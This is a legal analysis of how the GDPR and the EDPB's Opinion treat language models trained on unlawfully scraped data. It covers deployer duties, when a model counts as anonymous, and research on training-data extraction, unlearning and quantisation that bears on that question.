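Deployers can object that this duty assumes knowledge they do not have. The DSK accepts that they usually have no influence over training, yet tells them to ensure that mistakes in training do not affect their own processing. Even developers may not know everything they have scraped, and Privacy World argues that the draft scraping guidelines in effect require them to keep "a defensible record of diligence". The objection is stronger for a deployer, such as a shop, that can neither inspect the dataset nor make a large developer answer its questions.

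The Board says the depth of the check depends on the risk. A shop whose chatbot rarely discusses people may need little more than the developer's answers and a search for known infringements, and it isn't expected to read through the millions of posts in the training data.

This makes the duty manageable in ordinary cases, but the risk depends partly on what personal data the model contains, which the deployer may not know until it has checked. Both deployers can enter names and see what the model returns, and the hospital can test the weights more thoroughly. These tests may reveal a danger to the forum users, but they cannot show whether the developer had a legal basis. If the developer refuses to explain where its data came from and the tests produce personal details, the deployer has good reason to choose another model.

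## Does making the model anonymous cure its unlawful origin?

If the developer makes its model anonymous before anyone deploys it, the unlawful training should not affect the model's later use (scenario 3, paragraphs 133 to 135 of the Opinion). The EDPB's reason is that the GDPR does not cover anonymous information. If operating the model involves no personal data, it needs no legal basis. The training remains unlawful, and authorities can still act against it and against the processing that made the model anonymous.

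A company needs a legal basis to process new personal data that it collects during deployment, such as the name and order number that a customer types into the online shop's chatbot, or the messages that patients send to the hospital. The Board considers that the lawfulness of this processing should not depend on how the developer trained the model.

A developer cannot get this result merely by calling its model anonymous. An authority has to assess the claim case by case.

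### The two-part test

Under paragraph 43, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training:

- that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model
- that someone obtains the data from the model's answers, whether or not they meant to.

The authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, given the cost, the time and the available technology. It should also consider that the model might leak. Exposing one person is enough for the model to fail the test, so the developer cannot rely on a low average risk if the chatbot reveals the village of the woman who posted about her router.

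Paragraphs 44 to 58 describe the evidence an authority may look at. Some concerns choices made before or during training, such as which sources the developer excluded and how it filtered out personal data. The developer may also have used differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that one person's data can barely change the result. Later evidence includes audits and simulated attacks, such as membership inference attacks, in which the tester tries to work out whether a particular person's data were in the training set.

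No item on the list is conclusive, and passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks tested. The developer should document who tested the model, how, and with what results. If the authority cannot confirm that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has breached the accountability principle.

Much of this evidence will be unavailable to the forum developer because it can no longer filter the posts before training. To anonymise the finished model, the developer can only try to remove the data from it or retrain it.

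Output filters don't make a model anonymous. The Board treats them as measures that may make queries less likely to reveal personal data, but the risk of direct extraction remains because the data stay in the weights, where anyone with a copy of the model can still extract them.

### How much personal data can people extract?

Researchers have extracted personal data from several language models, but success depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on English web pages containing email addresses, phone numbers or Twitter handles, all taken from a public training dataset. Each model received the 200 tokens (words or parts of words) that came before each item, and only exact matches counted. GPT-J 6B, an older model trained on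 this dataset, returned 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers. The smaller and newer Llama 3.2 1B returned 167 and 161.

Rewording the English text cut the number of email addresses and handles to between a quarter and a third of the original. Faithful translation protected people less. Llama 3.2 3B returned 548 handles from the English text and 501 from an Italian translation, so a developer that tests its model only in English could miss leaks in other languages.

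This attack requires the text surrounding the data. Someone who has the woman's router post can usually find her village in it, so the model adds to the danger mainly if she has since deleted the post or the attacker has only part of it. But some attacks don't need that text. In an experiment in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent GPT-J 6B a blank email header 5,000 times. On average, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron, which were in the model's training data.

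In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that many such results reflect guessing. A model that sees a person's name and employer can often work out the email address from the usual pattern. They tested three models in 32 languages, and the largest model returned 527 email addresses, about 1% of those tested. By their measure of overlap, the prompts in these cases already contained an average of 90% of the address. When they excluded prompts with strong clues, recovery fell to almost zero.

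The Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation describe how to distinguish memorised data from guesses by comparing the results with and without one person's data. If a model trained without the woman's posts outputs the same village, the answer does not rely on her data, but if only the forum-trained model outputs it, that model probably still contains her data. It also matters whether a stranger can tell a memorised village from an invented one. In one of the Board's examples, someone correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell whose it is, and the Board does not treat this as effective identification.

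Luo and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt high estimates of leakage. They do not show that a particular model is anonymous, because a few people's data can be easy to extract even when average leakage is low.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports extracting large amounts of book text from models such as Llama 3.1 70B. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering book text from four commercial models despite their safeguards, although most attempts yielded 10% or less of the book. Models memorise repeated text more readily, and a popular book is likely to recur in training data far more often than a post about a router.

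### Can unlearning anonymise a finished model?

Machine unlearning would let the developer keep its model if it removed the forum users' data. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether it does with 400 fictional people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to memorise these details, then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of them.

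One method pushed the correct letters and digits to the bottom of the model's ranking of likely answers. The model then answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense and seemed to have forgotten them completely, but the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcode information by choosing the least likely characters. Another method largely prevented recovery when the researchers chose the most likely characters, but a wider search still came closer to the correct postcodes than random guessing did. A model trained without the data stayed at about chance level.

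The postcode test covered only five people, and the researchers had the model's weights, so the 97% figure does not estimate what a stranger could get from the shop's chatbot. It is more relevant to the hospital, which also has the weights and could run the same kind of search.

Data may also return without an attack. Companies often compress models by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) so that the models run on cheaper computers. According to *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), models unlearned on a benchmark of news text retained about 13% of the original model's knowledge on average, but about 54% after 4-bit compression. Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods in *DurableUn* and found that 4-bit compression restored forgotten content even in models that had passed an audit, while 8-bit compression did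 not restore it.

Other results are more encouraging. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression raised the score for remembered knowledge by 9.4 points on news text but lowered it by 5.4 on books. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little of their private data. Still, if the hospital compressed the forum-trained model just to fit it on its own computers, it might bring back villages the developer thought were gone.

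A developer may also struggle to prove that unlearning worked. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that a failed attack may mean only that the test was weak. If a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, a few real leaks among 1,000 records would be hard to distinguish from false positives. They add that removing some records can leave others more exposed. They want testers to validate their methods first on cases where the amount of leakage is known.

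Suppose the developer unlearns the woman's forty posts, adds a name filter and finds that the chatbot no longer reveals her village. This helps her, but it does not make the model anonymous. For that, the developer must show that the model does not reveal any forum user's personal data, even to people who hold the weights. On the current evidence, an authority should not accept approximate unlearning alone as proof that released weights are anonymous.

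Retraining without the posts is much safer, though it may be expensive. Preventing a model from learning identifying details during training can also work. In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) stopped models from learning to predict names and other words that appeared in only one person's records. They reported good privacy with little loss of usefulness, but their models were small and built to analyse text. Their method cannot remove what a chatbot has already learned from the posts.

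### The Hamburg authority's position

Hamburg's data protection authority (DPA) had taken a very different view of language models five months before the Opinion. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concluded that these models store no personal data, so storing one is not processing under the GDPR. The DPA accepted that a chatbot might produce personal data, but considered that after training the model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024).

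The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) inferred that unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of using the model in an AI system. People would still have rights over the system's inputs and outputs, including the rights to correction and deletion, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*.

On this view, every language model would start out in scenario 3. The Board agrees about the consequence of anonymity but does not accept that language models are always anonymous, because it considers that data absorbed in the weights can still relate to a person. A developer must therefore prove that its particular model is anonymous.

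The Board's argument is stronger. A model that returns a person's exact phone number must hold some information that leads to it, unless the prompt already contained the number. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), also states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. Luo and colleagues' findings support a weaker version of Hamburg's position, that models retain personal data less often than many people assume.

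Two days after the Hamburg paper, the law firm VISCHER took a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), arguing that the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who has access to the outputs.

### Can a model be anonymous for only some users?

In September 2025, the CJEU took a similar approach to personal data generally in *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing EU banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors and sent them to a consultancy with codes instead of names. The SRB argued that it did not have to tell the commenters about the consultancy, because the comments were anonymous to the consultancy.

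The Court rejected this argument. The duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, so only the SRB's own ability to identify them mattered. But the judgment supports the idea that the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

The EDPB builds on this in its draft Guidelines 02/2026 but sets limits. If a company is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify the people in them, the data become personal for the company too. A processor must adopt the perspective of the controller it works for. A contract that forbids identification can only supplement technical measures, and the EDPB warns against relying on a company's lack of motivation to identify anyone.

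The draft also covers AI models, which paragraph 82 treats as information aggregated into correlations. A model fails one of the draft's criteria for anonymity if someone can prompt it to reveal something about a particular person that relies on that person's data. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, and the Board does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

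Neither the Court nor the Board has applied this reasoning to the Opinion's scenarios. If it does apply, the forum-trained model could fall under all three at once:

| User | What it can access | Likely scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the original posts and unlimited queries | Scenario 1 |
| Hospital | The weights and unlimited queries, with filters it can remove | Scenario 2 |
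| Shop | Filtered answers from the developer's servers | Scenario 3, if neither the shop nor its customers can obtain forum users' data |

The shop's position is the least certain. Because its chatbot is available to the public, it has to consider what a determined stranger could extract, as well as what its own staff would try. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the draft does not specify whether to test the model's weights or its answers. Paragraph 43 of the Opinion could also support a stricter reading, since it refers to extraction by "another person" and to unintended disclosure of the model.

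If the shop does fall under scenario 3, it does not have to check how the developer trained the model, at least for the purpose of running it. The shop would then have the least reason to ask questions, even though it also has the least access. It should ask anyway, because its position depends on filters that the developer controls.

A model can also lose its anonymity. Under paragraph 35 of the draft, if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data become personal again and the controller is accountable for processing them. The Board expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people. A new attack that gets past the shop's filter could therefore move the shop from scenario 3 to scenario 2. The shop would then need a legal basis for using the model, and the unlawful training would count in the balancing test. The shop's earlier use of the model would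 presumably remain lawful if the model really was anonymous at the time.

The developer could strengthen the filter or withdraw the service, but it could not recall the hospital's copy of the weights. A developer that plans to release weights therefore needs a wider safety margin from the start, and both the developer and its customers should repeat the assessment as attacks improve.

### Does the developer keep the benefit?

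Scenario 3 seems to let a developer train a model on data it had no right to use, anonymise the model and keep selling it. A competitor that paid for lawful data would have spent more on the same product. The forum user may also object to her posts being used at all, and anonymising the model later does not give her back the chance to refuse.

The Board's position follows from the GDPR's scope. The regulation protects people whose data an organisation processes, and it does not generally provide for confiscating products made with the help of a past breach. Once nobody can obtain the woman's data from the model, running it no longer exposes her.

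Authorities can still fine the developer for the original training and order it to erase the posts, which would prevent it from using them to train its next model. Article 83 GDPR lets authorities consider the financial benefit of a breach when they set a fine. But fines are capped, and a young company with little revenue might own a model worth far more than the maximum. Forum users can also claim compensation for damage caused by the training.

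It is less clear whether an authority could order erasure of the anonymous model itself. Paragraph 133 refers back to the corrective measures in paragraph 114, which include erasing the model. But the power in Article 58(2)(g) concerns personal data, and an anonymous model contains none, so an authority can probably order erasure only while the model still contains personal data. This gives a developer under investigation a reason to anonymise the model quickly. The authority could respond by restricting the model's use until the developer proves that it is anonymous.

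The law also controls the anonymisation step, because anonymisation is itself processing of personal data and needs a legal basis. In its draft guidelines, the Board presumes that anonymisation shares the legal basis of the processing before it, if both belong to the same activity and serve the same purposes. A developer that had no legal basis for the training has none for the anonymisation to share. It could instead rely on a legitimate interest in removing the data, and the benefit to forum users would count in its favour in the balancing test. If the posts include health data, the developer would also need an exception under Article 9, which may be harder to find.

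The objection is weaker for a large language model because anonymising one is difficult in practice. If the developer has to retrain without the posts, it loses most of what it gained from them. The objection is much stronger against a developer that scrapes unlawfully but uses effective differential privacy from the start. Its model might never retain anyone's data, so the developer could keep the full benefit, and the main deterrent would be the fine.
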